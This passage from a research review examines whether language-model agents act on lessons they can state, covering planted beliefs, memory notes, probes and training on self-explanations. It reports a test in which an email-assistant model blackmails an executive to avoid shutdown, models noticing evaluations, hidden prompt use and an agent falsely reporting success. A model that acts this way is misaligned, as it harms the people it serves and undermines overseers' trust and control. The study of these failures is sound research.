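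Sutradhar and Roger also ran the equivalent of removing the note. When they took a false fact out of the slot, the model trained at their chosen learning rate believed it no more often than the untrained model did. At higher learning rates, the model began to believe the fact even with the slot empty. In the version they kept, the weights hold a general tendency to treat the contents of the slot as known, and the text supplies the particular belief. A company might well want its agent to hold lessons this way, because it could correct a bad lesson by editing a sentence.

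Their strict way of counting works better for facts than for lessons. They treat "the provided facts say" as a sign that the model hasn't absorbed the fact. But an agent that writes "the report on the last accident recommends a copy" and then makes one is following the lesson, and it is right to name its source. The choice of measure matters a great deal on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where the share of responses that acted on the fact rose to about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never got above 0.2.

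Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the extra round of training may have taught the model to keep quiet about the slot without changing what it believed. The training rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot, which is part of what their belief rate measures. They therefore also looked inside the model for signs that it registered the fact as false, and found few. Tests of lessons could have the same problem. If developers train an agent on the tests they later use to evaluate it, a high score will mainly show that the training worked on those tests.

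The study also gives a good reason to use matched controls. In one test, a model acting as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The 27B model used the affair to pressure him in 121 of 240 runs before training and in 33 of 240 after both rounds of training. The training was meant to make the model believe facts in its prompt, not to discourage blackmail. If it had included a lesson about blackmail, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the whole drop look like the lesson's effect.

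### What behavioural tests can miss

A model may recognise that it is being tested. If the database agent makes copies only when a job looks like an evaluation, it will get good results without having the disposition. Sutradhar and Roger cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. In Sutradhar and Roger's own blackmail scenario, though, the trained 27B model said the situation was a test in only 5 of 120 runs. That count was 3 of 120 with a planted fact that the mailbox was a real corporate account, and between 0 and 5 when they edited the scenario's text.

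These figures are low, but they count only the runs in which the model said it suspected a test, and a model might notice a test without mentioning it. Training had also penalised this model for mentioning its instructions, which may have made it less forthcoming in general. The figures come from one fairly small model in one scenario, so they are weak evidence about the most capable systems. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding test cases among ordinary work, or by checking records of the agent's work for real customers. They can also compare the runs where the model mentions a test with the runs where it doesn't. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning that suspecting a test affects what the model does, but finding no difference wouldn't rule this out.

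A model may also be acting out a role. Sutradhar and Roger decline to claim that a model believes what they tell it about its own situation, such as whether it is in real use, because it would behave the same way if it were only going along with them. The comparison with pretending in *Believe It or Not* helps detect shallow acts, which tend to fail once someone tells the model to scrutinise its answers. It helps less if the careful conduct belongs to a stable assistant persona that the tests never disturb. To check for such a persona, a tester would have to repeat the jobs late in long conversations and after trying to push the model into another character. Researchers can also probe the model's internal states, but those methods have their own uncertainties.

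The opposite mistake is to conclude that a disposition is absent when something is masking it. Slocum and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when they planted facts about recent events. The trained model declined to answer open questions about these events about 20 per cent of the time, because they fell after its knowledge cutoff. The untrained model declined about half the time. The researchers scored only the answers they got. Counting refusals as disbelief would have led them to underestimate how well the training had worked.

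Leaving out refusals can also hide useful information. An agent that refuses every deletion job never shows whether it would have made a copy, and a customer who needs the job done will want to know how often it refuses. Testers should therefore report refusals separately, then try to remove whatever might be masking the disposition, for example by giving the agent permission to write to another disk, allowing it more time, or deleting an instruction to keep costs down. If it then makes copies, it had the disposition all along. If it still doesn't, something else nobody has thought of could be masking the disposition, but this becomes less plausible with each change that makes no difference.

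## Whether models act on lessons they can state

Researchers have measured knowing-doing gaps in games, personal advice and cancer care, and the sizes they report differ enormously. The experiments test whether a model acts on something it has just worked out or endorsed, which should be easier than acting on a lesson from a past error. A wide gap would therefore suggest that the database agent is unlikely to act on its lesson, but a narrow gap wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything from losing a database.

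### Pressing the familiar button

The best-known measurement comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which used a bandit task, named after the slot machine. A player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons. Each button's payouts vary randomly around an average that the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button so far earns a reward now, but the player can only find out whether another button is better by trying it.

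A standard solution, the upper confidence bound method, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the worked examples that Schmied and colleagues generated for training, the score was

score = average reward so far + √(1/n)

where n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. A button pressed four times with an average of 0.54 scores 1.04, and one pressed three times with an average of 1.13 scores 1.71. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about. An untried button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button before settling on any.

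The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Over 64 games, its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time (89 per cent in the paper's appendix), meaning that the button it scored highest really did have the highest score. Yet it pressed the top-scoring button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it made a "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper is not entirely clear about whether these are shares of the correctly reasoned presses or of all presses, but in either case greedy choices outnumbered top-scoring ones by nearly three to one.

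A greedy choice can differ from the best one only while some buttons are still untried. So the model typically failed by working out that it should try a new button and then pressing a familiar one. When the researchers made it try every button at the start of each game, it came close to the standard method's results. It could act on information it already had, but it was bad at giving up a reward to learn more. That is still worrying for the database agent, because making a backup, like trying a new button, has an immediate downside and a benefit that comes only later.

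Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for what they earned. Both lost less reward compared with the best possible play, and the 2B version tried more of the buttons, though still too few. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share the 2B version tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence is that the two smaller models played better, and the researchers had measured the gap itself on the 27B model. A model might also play better because it reasons better, without the gap narrowing.

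The 2B model did about as well as the standard method when it was trained to imitate the method's presses without the reasoning behind them. If a recall test showed that the model trained this way couldn't state the rule, the model would be the opposite case needed for a double dissociation.

### Trusting a known liar

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which one of two options pays a point each round and a source reports the results. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the two options may have swapped values, or the source may have started reporting the opposite of every result, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which. The prompt therefore includes a verified record of one later round. If the record contradicts the source's report of that round, the source is lying and will keep lying.

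For each history, models answered one prompt asking whether the source was lying and another asking which of two new options wins. The only evidence about the new options was what the source reported. A model that has recognised the source as a liar should choose the option the source reported as losing.

Two Qwen 2.5 models recognised a lying source at least 93 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B almost always did. But on the histories where they had recognised the liar, the Qwen models chose the right new option in only 12 to 20 per cent of cases and Llama in 37 to 44 per cent, while guessing would have given 50 per cent. The Qwen models followed the report of the source they had called a liar more than 80 per cent of the time.

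The gap is real but narrower than it sounds. Because the prompts were separate, the model chose between the new options without seeing its earlier verdict that the source was lying. It had to reach that verdict again, reverse the report and answer with a single letter, without writing anything else. When the models were told outright in the prompt what had happened to the source and the options, they answered the second question correctly about 99 per cent of the time. They could act on the verdict when it was given to them, but they couldn't supply it themselves. An agent that has the lesson in its notes might therefore do better than one that has to think of it unprompted, although agents also repeat failures they have recorded.

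The models' knowledge may also be less reliable than their answers to the first question suggest. When nothing had changed and the record matched the report, the 72B Qwen model called the honest source a liar 38 per cent of the time. Some of its correct verdicts may therefore come more from a tendency to accuse than from the evidence. Nik Khah notes that models might clear honest sources more often if they could reason first.

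### Reasoning about values

Giving models more opportunity to reason doesn't always help them act on the values they state. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, 2026) collected 4,941 dilemmas that someone might want advice on. For each one, they asked a model which of ten broad values, such as security or achievement, the advice should encourage or discourage. The model then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four written steps of reasoning, and other language models judged which values the advice promoted.

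GPT-4o scored 0.451 for agreement between stated values and advice when it answered immediately, and 0.422 when it reasoned first. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random labels score about 0.30. In a smaller comparison on 500 dilemmas, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.477 to 0.498. The researchers call the failure "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the behaviour match. For example, GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning but left it out of the advice.

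However, the scoring treats an absent value as neutral, so a model that favours security loses marks for sensible advice that doesn't touch on security, even though omitting a value is different from acting against it. The judging also agreed imperfectly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which Rakshit and colleagues built a system that compared GPT-4o's text with its stated values and corrected the differences. Correcting the final advice raised the score from 0.451 to as much as 0.577, while correcting only the reasoning and then generating new advice raised it from 0.432 to 0.444 at best. The system detected values with the same method used in the final scoring, which biases the scores in its favour. But people who compared the texts without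 knowing which was which also preferred the corrected ones, and by a larger margin when the system had corrected the advice itself. Correcting the reasoning improved the advice so little that the reasoning can't have much influence on it. Millière saw the same thing in R1, when safety concerns in its reasoning disappeared from its answers.

### One belief behind many answers

The strongest evidence against a wide gap between what models state and how they act is in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). The paper examines whether a model's answers and decisions are consistent with a single underlying degree of belief.

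The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The model answered 16 separate prompts for each case. Three required an estimate of how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model should make the same choice when told to screen if the chance of disease is at least a third, when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, and when told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

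Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number z for each case, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. They assumed that the probability p of saying yes to a given decision prompt depends on z in a simple way:

logit(p) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Each decision prompt has its own α and β, fitted on other cases, and β must be positive so that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β. If β were 5 and α were 6.93, for example, that point would be a belief of 20 per cent. A model with a belief of 30 per cent would then say yes about 94 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 15 per cent would say yes about 15 per cent of the time. With a large β, the model switches sharply from no to yes as its belief passes that point, and with a β near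 zero, the belief hardly affects the decision.

The researchers inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and predictability generally rose with capability across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

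What the best models state is a good guide to what they choose. For these models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The strongest model also came closest to applying the threshold in its instructions, and it mostly made the same choice whether a problem was framed as a bet or as a pair of costs. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

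But a model can be coherent and still wrong, if it consistently underestimates the risk and declines to screen people who are ill. Every prompt also told the model which question to decide, and most gave it the rule for deciding. The database agent, by contrast, has to notice for itself that a deletion job raises the question of a backup. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, where the model gained nothing by ignoring its belief and had no long list of commands to run between the belief and the decision. They leave longer tasks to future work.

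They also found that a model's belief can depend on the session. They had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from statements that followed the same reasoning. This complicates the advice to put recall questions in a fresh session, because the agent may answer differently there than it would have in the session where it did the work.

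### Right reasoning and wrong decisions in cancer care

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a small gap between models' reasoning and their answers in harder and more realistic decisions. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions, most of them from clinical guidelines. The right answer was often to hold back, for example by asking for a genetic test result before choosing a drug. A program that used no language model scored the answers and flagged cases where the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer wasn't fully correct. This happened in 3 to 9 per cent of decisions, depending on the model.

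These percentages are low partly because the models often didn't work out the right step, and so couldn't fail to act on it. All nine answered fewer than 42 per cent of the items correctly. Suppose a model got 30 per cent of the items right and, in another 9 per cent, stated the right step without choosing it. If it also stated the right step in every item it got right, it failed to act on that step in 9 of every 39 items where it stated it, or 23 per cent. If it stated the right step without choosing it in only 3 per cent of items, the figure would be 3 in 33, or 9 per cent. On either figure, these models are far more consistent than Gemma 2 was with its buttons.

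The measure can also err in both directions. If a model lists four possible steps, including the right one, and picks a wrong one, it may not have known which was right. Another model may know the right step but never write it down. Zhang and colleagues found that the more cautious models in particular named the correct step but did not recommend it. In some of these models, caution may have masked a disposition to choose correctly.

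The gaps are therefore widest in older or smaller models, or where the model couldn't write out its reasoning, and narrowest in recent models that reasoned before a single decision. This fits the trend Smolin and Wilder found, but it doesn't establish that better models have closed the gap, because the tasks also differed. The bandit task takes 50 steps and penalises impatience, whereas a screening decision takes one step. Running the bandit task and the lying-source game on current models, with and without written reasoning, would help show whether the models or the tasks explain the difference.

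### What a probe can add

These studies all infer what a model knows from what it writes. Another approach is to examine the model's activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short descriptions of patients, of which 144 involved a hazard, such as an emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144, or 45.1 per cent. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations to tell hazardous from benign cases, and it reached an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. They subtract one figure from the other and report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

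AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one:

AUROC = P(score of hazardous case > score of benign case)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The 45.1 per cent is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model actually flagged, and a model that never raised an alarm would score zero. AUROC measures how well something ranks cases, whatever the cut-off for an alarm, while sensitivity depends on where the cut-off is. Suppose a system gave every hazardous case a score of 0.4 and every benign case 0.2, but raised the alarm only above 0.5. Its AUROC would be 100 per cent and its sensitivity zero. Subtracting one from the other would suggest a complete failure to use what it knew, when all it needed was a lower cut-off.

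A fairer comparison also counts false alarms. The model correctly passed 84.4 per cent of the benign cases. For a system that only answers yes or no, the equivalent of AUROC is the average of the two rates:

(45.1 + 84.4) / 2 ≈ 64.8

On that basis, the gap is about 33 points instead of 53. Asking the model for a probability in each case and calculating an AUROC from those would be better still, because a yes or no doesn't show how high a risk the model assigns. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a small model's stated probabilities might be a poor guide to its other answers, but the comparison would at least use the same measure on both sides.

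The probe also had the advantage of learning from physicians' labels on cases from the same collection, whereas the model had only its instructions. Some of the probe's success may have come from recognising who wrote the cases rather than danger to patients. A single physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages, nearly all benign. A detector that only recognised whether a physician had made up the case would catch 92 per cent of the hazards and correctly pass 73 per cent of the benign cases, an average of about 83 per cent. The probe scored well above that, at 98.2, so it probably detected more than the source.

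Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model use what the probe had found. They took the average difference in activations between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it to the model's activations as it answered. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A weaker setting corrected 5 and lost 5, while a random vector of the same strength as that weaker setting corrected 7. On Yetman's account, altering a representation must change the behaviour to match, as it did with the Othello boards, and here that mostly didn't happen. Either the model makes little use of this information, or the intervention was too crude to change it in the right way.

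### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede argue that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, must be grounded in behaviour. The probe study gives a good reason to agree. Physicians labelled the cases, and the probe found a pattern in the activations that matched their labels, but nothing in the activations themselves marks that pattern as being about hazards. If the pattern hardly affects what the model does, calling it the model's knowledge means little more than that someone else could extract the answer from it. Someone could also extract the answer from the description of the patient, so extracting it from the model isn't enough to show that the model knows it.

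Probes have been misleading about beliefs in a similar way. In *Believe It or Not*, ordinary probes classed planted facts as true whether or not the model would keep believing them when challenged with arguments. Smolin and Wilder take a milder position. They argue that behavioural tests complement work on a model's internals because the tests specify what that work is trying to explain.

The best reply is that tests only sample an agent's behaviour. A tester can watch the database agent do a few hundred jobs, but a disposition also covers jobs nobody has set, including ones where the agent has no reason to suspect a test. Two agents could behave identically in every test and still have internal differences that affect what they do later. An engineer can tell that a glass is fragile by examining its structure, without dropping it. On Lewis's account, that structure is the causal basis of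 the disposition, so finding it would be more direct evidence than watching for the response.

Engineers know which structures make glass fragile because people have broken a lot of glass. Evidence from inside a model likewise depends on observed behaviour, but not necessarily on behaviour in the particular case. Researchers might find an internal state that reliably precedes backups across many kinds of job, and find that suppressing it stops the backups while strengthening it brings them back. They could then look for that state in an agent that had never had a deletion job, and finding it would be evidence of a disposition the agent had not yet shown in its behaviour. The hazard probe doesn't meet this standard, because its researchers could read the pattern far more reliably than they could use it to change what the model did.

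## Lessons kept as written notes

A written note is much easier to experiment on than a pattern of activations, because a tester can read, delete or edit it. Notes are also the usual way for an agent with fixed weights to learn from failure. After the agent attempts a task and gets feedback, such as an error message or a low score, it or another model writes down what went wrong and what to do next time. Software then puts the note into the agent's context before the next attempt.

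Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced an early form of this, Reflexion, in 2023. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as storing, in words, the reflections an agent derives from feedback on its task. Later systems differ mainly in what they keep. For example, ExpeL extracts general insights from many practice tasks, and ReasoningBank draws lessons from successes as well as failures.

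If a note about backups gives the database agent a disposition to make copies, that disposition belongs to the model and the note together. The disposition exists only if the note governs what the agent does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

### Notes that changed nothing

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws into empty holes to release boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up one of a few free holes, and the level is lost once none is left. Further moves then stop working, but the game doesn't announce the loss.

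The researchers took 24 levels that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had lost, restarted the board and let the model try again. In some retries it had no memory of the failed attempt, in others it had the full record, and in others it had a summary it had written itself. They also ran a smaller version with two related models. None of the 126 retries completed the level, and 79 per cent ended in exactly the same dead end as before. The retries without memory failed too, so the notes neither caused nor prevented the failures.

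The summaries suggest why, since in all 24 the agent blamed a faulty click or missing information and never mentioned that the free holes had run out. In fifteen, it advised carrying on with the failed plan in the next attempt. The summaries recorded what the agent had done but not the real reason it failed. So these agents never had the right maxim, unlike Ryle's chess player, who has it but can't use it.

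Zhang and colleagues conclude that a record of failure helps only if it contains a causal lesson that constrains the next plan. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because no retry came with a correct explanation. The nearest evidence is a separate experiment across all six games, in which they gave Sol a card stating the rules. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43 to 88 per cent, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 per cent. A better note would probably have helped somewhat without solving the problem.

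Stronger models may also need less help. On one hard level, GPT-6 Astra, which could write code as it played, hit the same dead end on its first five attempts and cleared the level on its eighth. A human player cleared it on the third attempt.

Poor notes also explain a result from Zhu and colleagues, who tested agents on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An agent that reflected on its own attempts and stored the lessons completed 76.5 per cent of new tasks, compared with 76.4 per cent with no notes. In the researchers' own method, different models attempted each practice task, another model compared the attempts, and two reviewers had to approve each lesson. With those notes, the same agent completed 85.1 per cent. The agent could evidently use notes, but its own barely helped on new tasks.

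Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared 32 people with four designs for agents that learn from repeated play. The games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game about trapping a cat. In each, the obvious move is often a bad one. A beginner at Othello tends to flip as many discs as possible, for instance, which can leave few good moves later. The researchers called a position a trap if the obvious move was much worse than the best one available, and measured

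trap avoidance = (traps where the player's move beat the obvious move) / (all traps)

along with more specific measures for each game. Each person played at least 11 games. Between their first three games and their last three, all 12 people who played Four in a Row moved closer to the choices of a program that solves the game, and all nine who played the cat game got better at closing off escape routes. The weakest result was for keeping moves open in Othello, where 7 of 11 improved. The agents sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared in later games.

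Many of these agents had written down sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but still didn't use them to rule out bad moves. This failure is much closer to Ryle's chess player than the failures in Bolt Unscrew are. But the agents also made more basic mistakes, such as miscalculating where a piece would land, which no strategic lesson could correct. People also have an advantage in this comparison, because practice changes their brains, while these agents had to learn without having their weights trained on the games.

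### Erasing a technique

The best evidence that notes can govern behaviour comes from Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents, which they call Eko, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours without assigning them a task. Every hour the software cleared each agent's context and reset its island, but left its memory files in place.

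The agents learned partly from failure. One had recorded as a fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. After failing to reach the island's highest point, the agent found that it could place the rock, used it to climb up, and wrote down the method.

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents with blank memory files. On one task, getting objects onto the highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the novices 3.5. All the agents used the same weights, so the difference must have come from the files.

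Cloos and colleagues erased single pieces of knowledge from the agents' files to find out which ones mattered. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. Another agent had found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But in a different task it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

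The towers show fairly clearly that the disposition belonged to the model and its notes together. Its causal basis, in Lewis's sense, had two parts: the sentences about the rock and the model's readiness to use what is in its files. Without the sentences, the model usually couldn't build more than two towers (only 2 of the 13 novices did), and the notes couldn't build any without a model. The edited agent had permission, time and a reason to make more blocks and still didn't, so erasing the sentences removed part of the basis rather than merely masking a tendency that remained in the weights.

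One could instead say that the note was only one of the agent's circumstances, never part of the agent. On this description, the model was disposed all along to throw the rock whenever it read that doing so makes blocks. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The researchers chose three agents for these deletions and ran each version five times per task, so this is a small experiment. The erased notes were also mostly techniques for achieving something, which makes Eko good evidence that agents can use know-how from notes, but weaker evidence that notes can restrain them. An agent that has run out of blocks while building towers has a reason to use a note about making blocks, whereas a note about backups has to stop the database agent from acting when nothing has gone wrong yet.

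### How much came from the errors

An experienced agent may do better than a novice because it read about past failures, because its note was the best of many tried, or simply because it had a note at all. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) uses a matched control to separate these explanations. Mitra and Saluja registered their main comparisons and decision rules before looking at the data.

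The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its built-in reasoning turned off. A larger model, not the agent itself, read records of the agent's failures and wrote short notes of the form "when this happens, do that". The larger model tried each note on practice cases, kept it if the score improved, and repeated the process. The control used the same writer, procedure and practice scores, but the writer saw a fixed sentence instead of the failure records.

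The main test used 2,997 decisions in a shop's customer service. Each case stopped an artificial conversation at a single point, where the agent might have to choose between changing an address and asking a question first. With the standard setup, the agent was right 70.3 per cent of the time. With notes whose writer had seen no failures, it was right 76.8 per cent of the time, and with notes based on its failures, 80.9 per cent. The total gain divides in two:

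80.9 − 70.3 = (76.8 − 70.3) + (80.9 − 76.8) = 6.5 + 4.1

The study gives the last figure as 4.0, calculated from unrounded numbers, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 5.7. So reading about the failures probably helped, though by less than the 5 points Mitra and Saluja had set in advance as worthwhile. About 60 per cent of the improvement over the standard setup came without reading about the failures, so comparing the finished notes only with that setup would have overstated the benefit of the reading by a factor of 2.6.

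Most of the gain didn't depend on the failures because the writer's instructions already stated the rules it was meant to teach. The control's entire gain came on one of the three kinds of task, where the instructions spelled out the rule. The writer only had to find wording that the small model would follow, which it could do by trying different notes and checking the score. In a separate test of single lessons, the most useful one was to change the address first, and the control's writer had produced almost the same sentence without reading about any mistakes.

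The control included some information about errors, since a low practice score indicates that the agent went wrong, though not how. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from knowing that errors occurred, but a lesson needs more content than a score provides. Even the remaining 4 points show only that reading about mistakes helps a writer phrase a known rule, not that the writer discovered a rule from the mistakes.

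The advantage also did not carry over to whole conversations. In 456 of them, the agent succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time with the standard setup and 81.6 per cent with the lessons. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3, so a small benefit remains possible. The lessons did seem to change the behaviour they targeted, since the number of conversations in which the agent changed the items in an order before the address fell from six to none. But even if that mistake had made all six fail, avoiding it would have raised the success rate by only 1.3 points. An agent can acquire the disposition a lesson describes and still do no better overall if the lesson concerns a rare mistake.

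Four of the 12 candidate lessons tested individually pushed the agent to ask or confirm again, and each of the four made it perform worse in at least one kind of case.

Mitra and Saluja tested a neutral note on a second benchmark, which measures whether a model calls the right software functions. The note told the agent only that it could call functions and should use them as needed to handle each request. The agent scored 4.5 points higher with this note than with no note (interval 0.7 to 8.4). With eight lessons based on its failures, it scored 0.5 points higher than with no note, and the interval included zero. Some of the apparent learning from notes may therefore come from having any extra text in context.

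This last comparison is much less reliable than the main result. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the neutral note with the lessons, and an audit judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, mostly because correct responses were marked as wrong. On the sound items, the neutral note's gain fell to 3.4 points, and the interval included zero.

All these results come from one small model and two benchmarks, with notes written by models from a single family. A more capable agent might learn more from its failures, or it might already follow the rules and have less to gain. The customer service tests also used isolated decisions, so the agent couldn't explore or recover from a bad choice.

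### Wrong lessons

An agent that follows its notes can also be misled by them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent failed with notes at a task it had solved three times out of three without them. They had a language model compare the runs, and it traced 52 per cent of the failures to a note the agent had followed. Most often the note was wrong. In other cases the agent misused a sound note or applied it where it didn't hold. One false rule, contradicted by the record it came from, was that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp.

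The other 48 per cent showed no link to any note. Agents also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without notes, it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it usually solved. With one set of notes it failed 6.5 per cent, and 4.5 per cent when it could also look up the run behind each note. So notes don't always cause the losses that follow them, and good notes can make an agent more reliable.

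An agent can also write its original mistake into the lesson, which Zhu and colleagues call the self-confirmation trap. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it, the system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to try the forbidden payment again with the steps reordered. The term does not cover an accurate record of the failure or a new error that the agent makes while writing the note.

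Three people checked the stored notes from a set of shop tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They found that 22 per cent of the notes were traps when the agent had reflected on its own attempt, compared with 5 per cent when the method used several models and reviewers. The paper doesn't give the number of notes, so it is hard to say how precise these rates are.

Zhu and colleagues then took new tasks for which the agent retrieved a known trap and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. The agent repeated the error in 50 per cent of runs with the bad note in place, 30 per cent with the note removed and 20 per cent with it corrected. A correction is close to a reversed lesson, so this is some evidence that the note's content mattered. If the runs are independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the reduction from removing the note is 3 to 37 points. The interval for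 the further reduction from correcting it is −5 to 25 points, so that part could be chance. The agent also made the error fairly often without the note, so the note strengthened an existing tendency.

Notes about success can also cause errors. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models do a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, changed one detail of the service without announcing it, and then set a similar task. In one example, the field for an event's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The description given to the agent listed the new name, but the agent used the old one. The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was scheduled.

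The effect was largest when the service's documentation was incomplete. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, those with valid experience in all of them, and those with outdated experience in only 23 per cent. At most 6 per cent of experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Outdated experience did less harm when it was in a memory file or a retrieved note than when it was earlier in the same conversation, but it still lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

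The most worrying result for the database agent is that a standing instruction can lose its effect after one success. When Xu and colleagues told agents in their general instructions to check the documentation before writing anything, 98 per cent did so in the earlier task. After one success, only 4 per cent did so in the later task, though the instruction was still in place. When they put the same sentence next to the new request, every agent checked. Similarly, a note about backups at the top of the database agent's instructions might work for the first deletion but be ignored after one that went smoothly.

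Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. Having them check, before they reported success, what they had actually stored worked better. Among agents with out-of-date experience, this raised the success rate from 23 to 69 per cent with incomplete documentation and from 46 to 91 per cent with complete documentation. These agents still tried the old method first, but most noticed that it had failed and corrected it. Checking afterwards would not prevent an agent from wrongly deleting a database.

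## Lessons from a model's own failures trained into its weights

Training a lesson into the weights instead of storing it in a note removes the need to retrieve it, because the model uses the changed weights in every session. But the lesson's effect is harder to isolate, because a tester can delete a sentence from a memory file and see what changes, but has no simple way to find and remove the weights that carry a particular lesson.

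### Training on explanations alone

In September 2026, researchers tested Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), in which a model explains its own attempts at a task and then trains only on the explanations. They wanted to know whether learning to explain what happened would change the model's later behavior.

The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model working as a coding agent. It received a description of a software bug and tried to fix it by reading files, editing them and running commands. It then got a summary of its attempt, its final changes to the code and the test results, and wrote four separate explanations. It was instructed to write a short paragraph that named an important assumption or decision, weighed the evidence for it, corrected it if it was wrong, and described when the lesson would apply. In one failed attempt, a name used inside a program clashed with a name that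 users could choose for their own data. The agent fixed the clash in one function but missed it in another. In its explanation, it recommended checking related functions whenever internal names might clash with names chosen by users.

Training then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one token of an explanation, hᵢ is everything in the model's context before that token (the task, the record of the attempt, the test results and the explanation so far), and N is the number of explanation tokens in the batch. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the explanation tokens. The agent's commands and edits appear only in hᵢ, so the training never directly rewards or penalises an action. After each update, the model attempted more tasks without any explanations in its context, and the cycle repeated.

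Before training, the model solved 44.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems kept separate from the training tasks. After 20 ROFT updates, it solved 49.2 per cent, while a version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for passing tests, solved 48.0 per cent after 40. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the reinforcement learning version solved 25.3 per cent. The paper gives two figures for ROFT on that benchmark, 26.8 per cent in its abstract and 29.0 per cent in an appendix. Only the second matches the appendix's count of 212 problems solved out of 731.

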